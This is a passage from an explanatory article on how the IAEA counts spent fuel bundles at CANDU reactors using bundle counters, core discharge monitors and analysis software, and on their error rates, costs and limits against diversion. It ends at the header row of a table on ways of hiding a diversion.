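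Designers can also place the detectors much further apart. *FUGM Hardware Operation Manual*, by Wenz, Menlove and colleagues, describes a monitor at Fugen, a Japanese heavy-water reactor, with two groups of detectors, one at each end of the chute that carried fuel between the core and the storage ponds. The smaller group, a pair of ionization chambers, was there to provide a second indication of direction. The order in which the two ends respond still gives the direction of a completed transfer. But if the fuel can fit between the two groups without triggering either, the detectors can't show what it does there. Closely spaced detectors follow the fuel all the way through, but they cover a shorter part of the route.

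### Bundles that come back

Direction matters partly because stations sometimes send bundles from the bay back to the reactor. *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection of irradiated fuel transfer*, a 1987 conference paper, reports these returns and says the IAEA should count the returned bundles too.

If 100 bundles enter the bay and four later return to the reactor, the bay holds 96, but a counter that ignored direction would show 104. The error of eight is twice the number of bundles returned, because each one raised the count by one instead of lowering it by one. If the reactor discharged the same four bundles again, the bay would hold 100 and the counter would show 108.

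Returns also affect the calculation of how many bundles are in the core. Four returned bundles take the place of four fresh ones, so the fresh fuel loaded would be four short of the spent fuel discharged. At Point Lepreau, an inspector who didn't know about the returns would calculate a core of 4,556 instead of 4,560 and might suspect that someone had loaded four undeclared bundles. The sum needs another term:

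bundles in the core = bundles there at the start + fresh bundles loaded + bundles returned from the bay − spent bundles discharged

Someone could also steal fuel through the port by moving a bundle from the bay into a fuelling machine and taking it elsewhere. A counter that registers the exit lets inspectors compare that movement with the station's records, though it can't show where the bundle went next.

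Returned fuel is harder to detect because it has had time to cool. Aydogdu and Tsang calculate that the gamma dose rate of a bundle falls by a factor of 3,000 in six years, to about 32 sieverts an hour at the surface. This is still very strong, but the same detectors have to work for both newly discharged and cooled fuel. If intensity falls with the square of the distance, an unshielded detector sensitive enough to register a six-year-old bundle 20 cm away would register a newly discharged one about 11 m away, because the square root of 3,000 is about 55. A newly discharged bundle would then trigger all four detectors in the illustration at once, and the order in which it passed them would be lost. This is another reason for narrow openings in the shielding, which make a detector's response depend more on where the fuel is than on how radioactive it is.

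The neutron dose rate falls much less, by a factor of only about four in the same six years. Aydogdu and Tsang mention a neutron detector as an alternative design for the port. It would have to detect a weak signal amid intense gamma radiation, and it would need heavy water or a plastic such as polyethylene to slow the neutrons so that it could count them efficiently. For most transfers, which involve recently discharged fuel, Geiger tubes are the simpler choice.

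### The simulator tests and the printed log

Before the counters went into service, Allen and Stirling tested their prototype on a fuel-transfer simulator, a rig that imitates the movement of bundles through the port. They used the results to discuss the detection limits the IAEA could expect. They also demonstrated the safeguards features and the printed logs of bundle movements that inspectors would receive.

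A simulator has an advantage over a trial at a working station because the testers know exactly what they moved. They can also repeat awkward cases that might be rare in normal operation, such as a reversal halfway through the port, and collect data much faster. To show with 95% confidence that a counter misses fewer than one transfer in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 transfers without a miss. That would take about 65 weeks at Point Lepreau's rate of about 46 pairs a week, but 50 hours on a simulator that made one transfer a minute.

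Those 3,000 transfers would cover only the conditions on the rig, not how the tubes and cables age in a radioactive room, or what happens when the station loses power or staff handle fuel in a way the designers didn't foresee. The simulator is good evidence about the decoding logic but weaker evidence about how often an installed counter would fail over several years.

The printed log lets inspectors find errors that they couldn't find from a total alone. Suppose a counter misses one pair and later records another pair that didn't exist. The total is correct, but comparing each movement with the station's records would reveal two discrepancies. At Point Lepreau, according to Hadfield and colleagues, inspectors compared the counter's records with the fuel-loading records every three months. Each comparison covered about 600 pairs, which was manageable but tedious to do by hand. A later system,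 which the IAEA Bulletin calls the VXI integrated fuel monitor, uses both neutron and gamma detectors to track fuel from the core to the pond.

### How the station's design affects the counter

The bundle counter depends heavily on fuel-handling equipment that other people designed for other purposes. Stirling, Allen and Shorey argue in *Spent Fuel Bundle Counters for the IAEA Safeguards Program* that the design of this equipment strongly influences both the cost and the effectiveness of a safeguards system. The CANDU 6 layout shows several ways this can happen.

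The number of openings affects cost most directly. Every port needs its own counter, with detectors, shielding, cables and a connection to the electronics. Any other opening large enough for a bundle also needs a yes/no monitor, camera or similar device. A station that sends all its spent fuel through a few ports is therefore cheaper to cover than one with many routes.

How fuel moves through the port determines what the counter has to measure. If a machine could move only one bundle at a time, and only inwards, a single detector might be enough. The CANDU 6 ram moves bundles in pairs, and a bundle can come back, so the counter has to measure both length and direction. Counting is easier because the bundles are all nearly the same length, cross a short gap in air, and follow a fixed path as the ram pushes them. The designers therefore know in advance where the fuel will be and what its signals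 should look like.

Where several reactors share a storage bay, as at Bruce A, one set of counters can cover more fuel, which saves money. But the gamma detectors at the port can't show which reactor a pair of bundles came from, so inspectors need the station's records or the core discharge monitors to find out.

Counters are easier to install if a station is designed with room for them. Whitlock writes in the *Brazilian Journal of Radiation Sciences* that bundle counters and core discharge monitors became part of the standard CANDU design through work that began in the late 1970s with Canadian support. In 1981, Smith and Head reported that installation was under way at the 600 MW stations, while similar equipment for the larger Bruce and Pickering stations was still in development.

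### The retrofit at Bruce B

The IAEA installed a counter at Bruce B, a four-reactor station in Ontario, as the station neared its first start-up, although the original design had made no provision for one. Ironside and Gordon (1985), in *Installation of an Irradiated Fuel Bundle Discharge Counter at Bruce NGS-B*, describe this as the first time the IAEA had retrofitted a counter to a multi-unit CANDU station at this stage and taken responsibility for the whole project.

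The IAEA still needed help from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the contractors, the manufacturers, the utility Ontario Hydro and the regulator, which all contributed to the counter's design, manufacture or installation. The installers had to fit their work around the crowded schedule of a 3,000 MW station preparing to start up. Ironside and Gordon report that the installers managed this and that the IAEA demonstrated the counter's performance. Ironside worked for Ontario Hydro and Gordon for an engineering firm, Monserco, so this account comes from people close to the project.

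An inspectorate that relies on the operator and its suppliers in this way has to consider whether any of them could alter the equipment, which is one reason the counters needed tamper-indicating features from the beginning. The inspectorate can't easily do without their help, because the people who built the fuel-handling system know best where a detector will fit and what might block its view.

The timing was awkward for the construction schedule but helped safeguards in two ways. No spent fuel had yet passed through the port, so people could work beside it without exposure to radiation from fuel transfers. The bay also held no spent fuel from the station, so the running total could start from zero. If the IAEA had waited until the station was running, it would have had to count the fuel already in the bay before it could rely on the new counter's total. It would also have had to fit the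 installation between fuel transfers, which operators can't postpone for long because the reactor refuels almost every day.

Bundle counters spread through the CANDU program more slowly than the installation at Bruce B might suggest. Sandia described its prototype in 1975, and by 1987, according to *Safeguards experience in the timely and unequivocable detection of irradiated fuel transfer*, most CANDU reactors had a bundle counter. This took 12 years even with a supportive government, a cooperative reactor designer and a fuel bundle that hardly varied from station to station.

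## How are detector signals turned into a count?

The bundle counter's microprocessor immediately works out each movement from the order in which its detectors respond. The core discharge monitor only stores readings, so inspectors have to identify the pushes afterwards.

At a reactor with Darlington's arrangement of detectors, each channel takes a reading every 11 seconds, or 7,855 a day. Larson and colleagues multiply this by 20 channels to get 157,100 readings a day, or about 14 million over a 90-day inspection period. A Darlington reactor discharges about 54 pairs of bundles a week, so those 14 million readings cover roughly 700 pushes.

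### Reading the graphs by eye

At first, inspectors looked for the pushes on graphs. *Proposed Integrated Data Acquisition System Nuclear Material Safeguards* describes three programs that Los Alamos wrote for this. COLLECT downloaded the data from an instrument that had run unattended for up to a month, CONVERT prepared the file, and REVIEW displayed it. For the core discharge monitor, an inspector identified the tall spikes in each day's graph, counted each one as two bundles, and compared the total with the operator's declaration.

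The electronics discarded statistically insignificant readings. According to Howell and colleagues, this cut 90 days of data from about 100 megabytes to between 10 and 20. Each stored reading has a timestamp, so the gaps don't cause problems later. But inspectors can't recover a discarded reading if it later turns out to matter.

### A program that looks for peaks

The 1993 report by Larson and colleagues describes a prototype program, CDM Analysis, that finds pushes automatically. On its first pass through the data, the program compares the signal with a sliding average and flags points more than 10% above or below that average. On the second pass, it groups flagged points that are close together in time and treats each group as one event, with the highest point as its middle. To find only the pushes, the user raises the threshold from 10% to 50%.

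The background in the Bruce trial was 1,300 counts a second, which would put the lower threshold at 1,430 and the upper one at 1,950. Noise of less than 1% would almost never reach the lower threshold, and the pushes, which at least tripled the reading, went far above the upper one.

Grouping prevents the program from counting one push several times. Without it, the program could have counted the small humps on some of the peaks at Bruce as extra pushes.

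The average has to slide because the background changes with the reactor's power and rises as the fuelling machine fills with spent fuel. But as the average rises, the same increase in counts becomes a smaller percentage of it, so the program can miss a push. Suppose the fuel already in the machine has raised the level to 4,000 counts a second, and the next pair adds 1,500. The new level is only 37.5% above the average, so it doesn't reach the 50% threshold and the program misses the push. Early in the visit, when the level was 1,300, the same push would have passed the threshold easily. Larson and colleagues recommended finding a more accurate method than the sliding average.

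A change in reactor power can also make the signal cross the thresholds, but it causes a lasting shift in the background, whereas the signal from a push rises and falls back. The program marks where the background starts to climb and where it flattens out, then compares the new level with the level at full power. In one start-up, it tracked the reactor from about 10% of full power through 21%, 33% and 51% to 100%. Howell and colleagues report that these estimates were accurate to within 5%, even though they came from a single channel.

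One push can appear in all ten channels on its side of the reactor, so the program must also recognize ten peaks as one event. The GRANDs' clocks disagree, so if two GRANDs are on the same face, the program looks for the peak closest in time, and if they are on opposite faces, it uses the crossed cables.

Suppose fuel leaves the east face and the northeast GRAND records the peak at 10:00:00. The northwest GRAND, which also receives the signal from one of the northeast detectors, records the same peak at 10:00:44. Its clock must be 44 seconds ahead, or four readings, and the program can correct for this when it compares the two records. If a peak then appears in one channel but not in others that should have registered it, the inspector has a reason to look for a fault or tampering.

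Howell and colleagues write that the 50% threshold finds all the refuelling spikes in a set of data. They don't compare the program's count with the station's list of pushes, or say how many other events it wrongly counted as pushes. Larson and colleagues wanted inspectors to use the program at this early stage to help with the review, and warned them not to let it replace their own examination of the data.

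### Finding the fuel channel and the burnup

Larson and colleagues also tried to work out which channel a pair of bundles had come from and its burnup. The count doesn't depend on either, but both would let inspectors check more of the operator's declaration. Burnup is especially useful to know because fuel that leaves the reactor early contains plutonium better suited to weapons.

Two detectors on the same face give a clue to the location, because the nearer one receives the stronger signal. The fuel's recent power affects both signals equally, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. If intensity falls with the square of the distance, then:

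signal at detector 1 ÷ signal at detector 2 = (distance from detector 2 ÷ distance from detector 1)²

The ratio does not identify a single channel, however. All the points on the reactor face that are twice as far from one detector as from the other lie on a circle, and several channels may be on or near it. Larson and colleagues fitted a formula for how the signal weakens with distance, but the measurements were too scattered for the formula to locate a channel.

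They then tried neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting internal weights. Their data covered about 30 days and 170 fuel discharges, 88 of them on the east face. They trained each network on some of the 88 and ran it on all 88. One network sorted the discharges into eight regions of the reactor face, another into four regions, and a third into four ranges of burnup.

| What the network had to identify | Events used for training | Correct out of all 88 | Correct among events it had not seen |
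|---|---|---|---|
| Eight regions | 63 | 72 (82%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Four regions | 32 | 68 (77%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |
| Four burnup ranges | 48 | 81 (92%) | 33 of 40 (82%) |

The last column matters most, because an inspector would use the network on new discharges. Howell and colleagues report the 82% for eight regions as a test-set score, but the breakdown by Larson and colleagues shows that it includes the training events. The network got all 63 of those right and only 9 of the 25 others, so it had largely memorized its examples. With so few new events, its true success rate on new discharges could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%. That is probably better than guessing, which would be right one time in eight if the regions were equally common, but far too low to check a declaration.

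The burnup network did much better on new events, but its task was easy. The data came from the reactor's start-up, when the operator was shuffling fuel, and covered only 90 of 460 channels. The discharged bundles had all been in similar positions along their channels, and their burnups happened to fall into four separate groups. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the result. In normal operation, a bundle's position in its channel would affect both its burnup and its signal.

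Both papers predict an accuracy close to 100% if the networks were trained on complete data, with pushes from all 460 channels and fuel from all 13 positions in each. The start-up data can't support a figure that high. The researchers left for later the question of whether a network trained at one reactor would work at another of the same type.

### One system for both counters

*Performance Results from the First Integrated NDA VXI Safeguards System* (Bot and Messner, 1997) describes the first permanent core discharge monitor, which had 64 detectors spread over a kilometre at one CANDU station. The number of detectors matches Darlington, which has 16 at each of its four reactors. The system needed three main computers and 17 other pieces of computerized equipment, and its expensive custom software was hard to adapt to other stations.

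In late 1992, the Canadian Safeguards Support Program, which develops equipment for the IAEA, began work on a more flexible system, the VXI Integrated Fuel Monitor (VIFM). It uses VXI, an industry standard for instrument modules that plug into a common frame. The VIFM can take from one to 96 detectors without redesign of its hardware or software.

The main component is a data acquisition module that works with several kinds of detector, including fission chambers and solid-state detectors. Keeffe and Truong, in *Canadian Safeguards Support Program*, list its first three uses as a bundle counter, a core discharge monitor and a yes/no monitor. The module can also run with just a laptop, which is convenient for short trials. The first systems went into several nuclear power plants around the world in early 1997. Some were simple bundle counters, while others combined up to five monitoring systems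 in one cabinet. All used the same software and types of hardware.

Bot and Messner describe the VIFM's time resolution as better than that of any existing IAEA system. Fast readings are especially important for a bundle counter. If the counter took one reading every 11 seconds, as the GRANDs did, a pair of bundles that crossed the port in ten seconds could trigger all the detectors within a single reading. The record would then not show the order in which the detectors were triggered, which gives the direction of travel. At the reactor core, faster readings show the shape of each peak in more detail. Bot and Messner hoped that software could use this detail to reveal more about how the fuel had moved.

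By 2011, inspectors could start from a summary file instead of the raw graphs. According to the IAEA's equipment guide, they compare this file with the operator's declaration and look for unusual movements. The software recognizes discharges whether the reactor is shut down or running. Before installing any unattended system, the IAEA runs it at headquarters on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it must later run between inspections. This catches early equipment failures and configuration errors, but simulated signals can't show how well the software works when fuel is handled in an unfamiliar way.

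### Comparing the core with the bay

Having both counters on one platform made it natural to analyse their records together. According to Alessandrello and colleagues, the IAEA's own software previously counted bundles by detecting the characteristic signal of a discharge in the core monitor's data. The IAEA then moved this work to the Integrated Review and Analysis Package (IRAP), which merges the core monitor's results with the bundle counter's.

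IRAP began as a program called CRISP. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, and the IAEA agreed in 2013 to develop it together. *Joint Partnership* (Smejkal, Nordquist and colleagues, 2014) explains that IRAP analyses data from several sensors and compares the results with the item movements the operator has declared. It also takes in data from electronic seals and surveillance systems. *IRAP* (Smejkal, Angelo and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a tool was needed because inspectorates' ability to collect data had improved much faster than their ability to analyse it.

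If the core monitor registers four pushes during a refuelling visit, eight bundles should later pass the bundle counter on their way into the bay. If only six arrive, one of the counters may have miscounted, the fuelling machine may still hold a pair, or the pair may have gone elsewhere. The operator's record provides a third count for comparison.

Over several months, the comparison can also show how often each counter fails, even though nobody knows the true number of bundles. Suppose the bundle counter registers 600 pairs and the core monitor has a matching push for 594 of them. The core monitor missed 6 of 600, or 1%. The reverse calculation gives the bundle counter's miss rate. If that is also 1%, and the two fail independently, both will miss about one pair in 10,000.

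The estimate depends on the counters failing independently, which is less certain when they share a platform. If the computer that serves both counters stops working, neither records the fuel, so their counts still match. The IAEA's unattended systems have backup power for short outages, which removes one shared cause of failure. Inspectors would also see a long gap in both records, but they could not tell from it how many bundles had moved.

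### Why fuel separators confused the older software

Alessandrello and colleagues report that at some stations that use the fuel separator method, the core monitor's hard-to-read signal also kept the combined analysis from working efficiently. The method follows from how these stations move their fuel. The channels at Bruce were built with a latch at one end to hold the row of bundles in place, and the fuelling machines used carriers to move bundles in and out. *CANDU 3*, a paper on a CANDU design with a single fuelling machine, describes the earlier arrangement at CANDU 6 reactors and Pickering, where the upstream machine inserts fresh bundles and the coolant drags the whole row towards the downstream machine. In the outer channels, where the flow is weaker, the upstream machine also inserts a loose piston that catches the flow and helps move the row.

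The downstream machine therefore has to take two bundles from a row pressing against it. Its separators find the gap between one pair and the next, push the pairs apart, and hold back the rest of the row while the machine stores the first pair in its magazine.

Alessandrello and colleagues don't explain why this makes the signal hard to read, but the mechanics suggest a reason. The row may advance, stop and shift again before a pair comes free, and spent fuel may already stick out of the core meanwhile. The radiation could then rise in several stages, and the signal from one pair could overlap with the signal from the next. Software that expects one clean peak for each push might count two overlapping peaks as one, or two stages of the same movement as two pushes. Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't separate the overlapping peaks.

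### Why the IAEA chose decision trees

The IAEA tested three kinds of machine learning on this problem. It first reduced the raw neutron and gamma counts to a set of features, which are measurements that summarize part of the signal, such as its height or duration. The three methods differ in how they reach an answer:

- A recurrent neural network processes a signal step by step and keeps a memory of what came earlier.
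- A decision tree asks a series of questions about the features, and each answer determines the next question.
- A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees.

A simple tree might first test whether the neutron rate had at least doubled. If it hadn't, the tree would report no discharge. If it had, the tree might then test whether the signal had stayed high for more than a minute, and report two pairs if so and one pair if not. These tests are invented, and a working tree would have many more. During training, the computer selects the tests and cut-off values that best separate the examples.

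The recurrent network gave good results but needed a lot of computing power and was harder to build into IRAP. The decision trees and random forests performed as well or better. Their results were easier to interpret, and programmers could rewrite the models in any language. In 2021, Alessandrello and colleagues reported that the IAEA had made the decision tree its main method for stations with fuel separators but had not ruled out changing to another.

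If the software's count differs from the operator's, an inspector can follow the decision tree's steps to see which feature of the signal led to the result, then check that feature and discuss it with the operator. A recurrent network's reasons are much harder to trace because its decision is spread over thousands of weights.

Training also requires examples with known answers. The obvious sources are the operator's refuelling records and the bundle counter. Using the operator's records would make the software partly dependent on the declarations it is supposed to check, so the bundle counter is the better source where its data are good.

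Alessandrello and colleagues report that the new algorithms' efficiency is more than 20% above that of traditional ones, but their abstract does not define efficiency. It could mean the speed of the analysis, which is not a measure of accuracy. In radiation measurement, the word usually means the share of real events that an instrument detects. In that case, if the traditional algorithms detected 70% of events, the new ones would detect more than 84% if the gain is relative, or more than 90% if it is in percentage points. Neither figure would account for false counts, which might also have risen.

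If efficiency means the share of bundles counted, the 20% figure also limits how efficient the older software could have been. No method can count more than 100% of the real bundles, so the old share was at most 100 ÷ 1.2, or about 83%, if the gain was relative, and at most 80% if the gain was 20 percentage points. In either case, the traditional analysis of the core monitor's data must have missed at least one bundle in six at these stations, although the bundle counter could still have registered the missed bundles when they reached the bay.

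## How well has the counting worked at operating stations?

Nobody appears to have published how often a core discharge monitor or a bundle counter at a working station misses fuel or registers fuel that wasn't there. Public evidence is better on whether the equipment keeps running, how much of the inspectors' time it takes, and whether the IAEA could still reach a conclusion about the fuel. The fullest account of a single station describes Point Lepreau in 2000, when the IAEA had installed only part of the equipment it wanted.

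### Point Lepreau in 2000

Bundle counters ran continuously at the ports to Point Lepreau's storage bay. Hadfield and colleagues write that, ideally, core discharge monitors would also have recorded the time and direction of each refuelling, so that inspectors could match the two sets of records. The station didn't have these monitors yet, and the cameras meant to watch the reactor faces had failed early. Other cameras covered the vault doors and airlocks. At the fresh-fuel ports, some smaller ports and the bay's cooling-water outflows, the IAEA relied on thermoluminescent dosimeters. These small crystals store energy from radiation and release it as light when heated, so they showed that radiation had passed but not when.

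Nothing therefore counted the fuel between the core and the port. Suppose the station loaded 1,200 fresh bundles in three months and the counters registered only 1,196 spent ones entering the bay. The inventory by difference would be 4,564 bundles, four more than the core can hold. The counters might have missed two pairs of bundles, a fuelling machine might still be holding the four bundles, or someone might have taken them elsewhere. Inspectors could look for the missing movements in the station's fuel-loading records and check the camera pictures from those times. But they had no second measurement to determine whether the counters had missed the bundles or the fuel had gone somewhere else.

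Even with the bundle counters working perfectly, a dishonest operator could also have made the numbers agree by recording only 1,196 fresh bundles as loaded. The fresh-fuel store would then have held four fewer bundles than its records showed, but inspectors physically counted it only once a year, in July. A large removal hidden this way in August might have gone undetected for eleven months, although the IAEA aimed to detect missing plutonium within three. Stealing fuel this way wouldn't have been easy, because the cameras and dosimeters would also have had to miss the removal.

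Hadfield and colleagues, who worked for the station and the Canadian regulator, acknowledge this reliance on the operator's records but don't report how often the quarterly comparisons found a discrepancy.

### Missed and false counts

Reports from other stations are favourable but contain few numbers. Allen and Stirling tested their bundle counter on a simulator, and Ironside and Gordon say only that the IAEA demonstrated the performance of the bundle counter at Bruce B. Bot and Messner call the first permanent core discharge monitor "quite successful" despite its complexity. In a two-page summary of results from its successor, they praise the signal quality but give no rate of missed or false counts.

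*Instrument Development for Safeguards Implementation on Spent CANDU Fuels in Korea*, by Lee, Cha and colleagues, describes three instruments that South Korea developed for its own national inspections of CANDU fuel. One verifies the spent fuel in the storage pool, one reads the serial numbers of bundles under water, and one checks fuel in dry storage. They report that all three instruments did well in field tests and that inspectors were using them. These instruments check the stock directly, so they could reveal an error that a bundle counter had made months before. Reading serial numbers can also reveal that someone has swapped one bundle for another, which a counter can't detect.

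Most of these assessments come from people who built, installed or used the equipment. The Canadian nuclear regulator, CNSC, is more independent. In 2016 it rated safeguards "satisfactory" at all five of the country's nuclear power stations, but the rating covered how well the operators met their obligations, not how accurately the IAEA's instruments counted.

The clearest evidence of a problem comes from the IAEA itself, in Alessandrello and colleagues' report that the traditional software had trouble counting discharges at stations with fuel separators. People can also make mistakes when they operate the equipment or review its data. Bot and Messner's system logged its users' actions, and the developers used the log to make the system easier to operate and to see where inspectors might need more training.

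### How many bundles make a significant quantity

Without a measured error rate, it is still possible to work out how large an error would matter. The answer depends on how much plutonium each bundle contains. CANDU fuel typically leaves the reactor with about 3.8 grams of plutonium for each kilogram of uranium it started with. For a bundle of the kind used at Point Lepreau:

- Plutonium in one bundle: 19.2 kg × 3.8 g/kg ≈ 73 g
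- Bundles that contain 8 kg: 8,000 g ÷ 73 g ≈ 110
- Time to discharge them at 92 a week: 110 ÷ 92 × 7 ≈ 8.4 days

The 3.8 grams is approximate because burnup varies with the reactor and how the operator manages the fuel. At 3.5 grams, a significant quantity would be about 120 bundles, or nine days of discharge, and at 4 grams it would be about 105, or eight days. Bundles that leave the core early contain less plutonium, so a thief would need more of them.

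In the three months between inspections, Point Lepreau discharges about 1,200 bundles, which contain 11 significant quantities of plutonium (8 kg each). A counter would have to accidentally miss more than 9% of the bundles before the missed fuel contained one significant quantity. The margin is smaller where several reactors share a storage bay. The four reactors at Bruce A together discharge 110 bundles, or about one significant quantity, in less than two days.

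Accidental misses of this kind would hardly help someone take 8 kg past a working counter. Moving 8 kg would take 55 pairs, and a counter that missed one pair in 100 at random would have a one in 10,000 chance of missing both of the first two. A thief would do better to disable the counter or find another route.

### How errors add up

A low miss rate is still valuable because each miss creates a discrepancy that inspectors have to explain. If the counter has a chance p of missing each crossing, it will miss an average of Np in N crossings, and the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each crossing normally involves a pair of bundles, and about 600 pairs cross the port at Point Lepreau in three months at full power. The values of p below are assumed for illustration, not measured.

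| Assumed miss rate | Expected missed pairs in three months | Chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 6% |

At a rate of one in 100, inspectors would find discrepancies on almost every visit and might start to treat them as normal. At one in 10,000, they would find one about every four years, and each would deserve a proper investigation.

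False counts raise the running total, whereas misses lower it. If q is the number of false counts per real crossing, the expected error in the total is N(q − p) pairs. If errors are rare and independent, the actual error varies around this by roughly √(N(p + q)). The shortfall grows in proportion to N when misses outnumber false counts, but when the two are equally common they tend to cancel out, and the typical error grows only with the square root of N.

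The next table compares these two cases, again assuming a miss rate of one in 1,000. It gives the errors in bundles so that readers can compare them with the 110 bundles that make up a significant quantity.

| Time without a correction | Pairs | Expected shortfall if the counter only misses | Typical error if false counts are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 600 | 1 bundle | ±2 bundles |
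| 1 year | 2,400 | 5 bundles | ±4 bundles |
| 10 years | 24,000 | 48 bundles | ±14 bundles |
| 40 years | 96,000 | 192 bundles | ±28 bundles |

The steady bias would reach 110 bundles after about 23 years, while the balanced errors would typically stay well below that for the life of the station. In practice, inspectors would check the total long before then, because they compared the counter's record with the station's every three months and checked the fuel in the bay with an underwater television camera each July.

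Some faults would bias the total much faster. If a detector fault made the counter record every pair as a single bundle, the shortfall would grow by 46 bundles a week and reach 110 in 17 days. The quarterly comparison should catch this easily because every entry would be wrong.

An undercount is more dangerous than an overcount. If the counter registers too many bundles, fuel seems to be missing from the bay and inspectors look for it. But if it registers too few, someone could remove as many bundles as it missed and the bay would still match the count. The operator would also have to falsify its own records to agree with it.

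Slow theft is harder to distinguish from counter error. The IAEA's 2011 equipment guide uses the term "bias defects" for diversions of small amounts over a long time, which inspectors look for by measuring samples very accurately. Where inspectors count whole items, the equivalent would be a thief taking one pair of bundles every quarter while inspectors attribute each loss to counter error. The thief would need 55 quarters, or almost 14 years, to collect 8 kg this way.

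Keeping a running total of the discrepancies would reveal the pattern much sooner, whereas inspectors who treated each quarter separately might never notice it. With misses and false counts both at one in 1,000, the normal error is about 1.1 pairs in a quarter. Over n quarters, it grows to about 1.1√n pairs, while the number of stolen pairs grows to n. After 11 quarters, the shortage would be 11 pairs, about three times the normal error of 3.6, and inspectors would have good reason to suspect more than chance. By then, the thief would have 22 bundles containing about 1.6 kg of plutonium.

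### Gaps in the data

A counter that stops working records nothing until someone repairs it. At Point Lepreau, for each day without data, inspectors could check about 13 bundles only against the station's records, at least until they next examined the bay. An outage would have to last more than eight days to cover a significant quantity, and inspectors would see the gap in the data.

The best public figure for reliability comes from *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016), a restricted report to the agency's governing board that later appeared on a law blog. It says the IAEA's unattended monitoring systems exceeded their target of 99% availability, and credits preventive maintenance and backup components. This covers all 162 systems the IAEA was then using in 23 states, of which 136 measured radiation. There is no separate figure for CANDU stations.

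The IAEA defined availability as one minus the number of system failures divided by the number of system uses, rather than the usual share of time that equipment is working. With 100 uses and one failure, the result is 99% whether the failure lasted an hour or a month. The report doesn't explain what counts as one use of an instrument that runs all the time. If the figure were a share of time, 1% of a 90-day period would be less than a day, or about 12 bundles at Point Lepreau.

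Maintaining the systems took a modest amount of work. In 2015, IAEA technicians made 38 maintenance visits and spent 510 days in the field, about three days per system. The IAEA's verification work in the field took 13,248 days that year, 26 times as many.

Averages like these can also hide a serious local failure, such as the loss of the vault cameras at Point Lepreau.

### Inspectors' time

The bundle counters at Point Lepreau ran unattended, but inspectors serviced them and the dosimeters every quarter, which meant spending considerable time in radiation areas with an escort from the station. They also checked that the reactor was running. By 2000, the IAEA was planning to run permanent cables from the counters to a dedicated safeguards room, from which the data could go directly to its offices in Toronto or Vienna. Electronic detectors that recorded the time, duration and energy of each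 event were replacing the dosimeters.

Whitlock and Trask reported in 2011 that the IAEA considered CANDU reactors sufficiently safeguarded, but at greater expense than other designs. They didn't give a figure for the extra expense. They worked for the company that designed the reactors, so they had little reason to exaggerate the expense, though they might have described the safeguards too favorably.

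The IAEA's figures for 2015 allow a rough comparison. All the countries in the table were under integrated safeguards, which permit less frequent and randomly timed inspections once the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in a state. The figures for inspection effort and cost cover each country as a whole, and the costs are IAEA estimates.

| Country | Power reactors | Inspections | Person-days of inspection | Cost (€ million) |
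|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 19 CANDU | 153 | 564 | 7.0 |
| South Korea | 4 CANDU, 20 light-water | 63 | 325 | 4.4 |
| Romania | 2 CANDU | 29 | 82 | 1.5 |
| Hungary | 4 light-water | 15 | 19 | 0.8 |
| Finland | 4 light-water | 11 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Slovakia | 4 light-water | 13 | 15 | 0.5 |

Canada and South Korea have many other nuclear facilities, so Romania is the most useful CANDU country for comparison. Inspectors spent 41 person-days there for each power reactor, compared with about five in Hungary and four in Finland and Slovakia. But Romania also has a factory that makes CANDU fuel and a research reactor. In countries under integrated safeguards, an average fuel factory took 23 person-days and an average research reactor took four. Subtracting those averages lowers Romania's figure to about 27 person-days for each power reactor, which is still more than five times Hungary's.

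This supports Whitlock and Trask's view that CANDU reactors cost more to safeguard, although one small country is weak evidence for how much more. Some of the difference probably comes from moving spent fuel to dry storage rather than from counting it as it leaves the reactor. Safeguards in Argentina, which has one CANDU reactor, cost €3.0 million, but the country also has other heavy-water reactors and a uranium enrichment plant, so the total is little help in estimating the cost for the CANDU.

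Other IAEA sources support this. Reactors that refuel while running, such as CANDUs, made up only 33 of the 254 power reactors under safeguards in 2015, yet Alessandrello and colleagues wrote in 2021 that data from CANDU facilities accounted for a large fraction of inspectors' verification work. The counters take less labour than having someone watch the fuel constantly, but a CANDU station still takes more work to inspect than a reactor that stays closed between refuellings.

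### The IAEA's conclusions

The IAEA draws a conclusion each year about the nuclear material in each state. For 2015, it concluded that all nuclear material in Canada, South Korea and Romania had remained in peaceful activities. For Argentina, it concluded only that declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities.

The difference arose because Argentina had not accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared material. How well the counters worked had nothing to do with it. A bundle counter at Argentina's Embalse station could be just as accurate as the one at Point Lepreau and still not support the broader conclusion, because it can't detect fuel at a place the state hasn't declared.

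These conclusions show that the counting was good enough for the IAEA to do its job, but they are weak evidence that it was accurate. They also draw on inspections, seals, cameras, satellite pictures and the state's reports. If nobody diverted any fuel in 2015, the IAEA could have reached the right conclusion even with a poor counter.

The newspaper article *Diversion of Nuclear Fuel for Arms May Go Undetected U.S. Admits* (1981) reports that IAEA officials had warned their governing board that they might soon be unable to account for all of Pakistan's nuclear material, because the country could now make its own reactor fuel. Pakistan's only power reactor at the time was a Canadian-built heavy-water reactor near Karachi.

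As long as Pakistan imported its fuel, the IAEA could compare the number of bundles loaded with the supplier's records. Once Pakistan could make its own bundles, an operator might load undeclared ones and remove them before they reached the storage bay. A bundle counter at the bay wouldn't count them, and the inventory by difference would still look correct because the undeclared bundles would be missing from both sides of the calculation. A core discharge monitor could have registered the extra pushes.

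## How do safeguards deal with fuel that could bypass or deceive a counter?

A bundle counter registers only the bundles that pass through one port, so it could work perfectly for years while someone secretly removed fuel by another route. Someone could also interfere with the counter or falsify the records that inspectors compare with its count. The IAEA therefore uses other checks alongside the counter.

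A 1980s IAEA booklet on fuel-cycle facilities explains why a CANDU station needs so many instruments. Inspectors can seal the cover of a light-water reactor, but a CANDU reactor has no equivalent place for a seal, and its bundles are small enough to remove by many routes. The booklet lists ways a state might divert fuel from such a reactor and hide the loss, and the signs inspectors would look for. The table below is based on that list.

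| Way of hiding a diversion | Possible sign | Main check |
|---|---|---|
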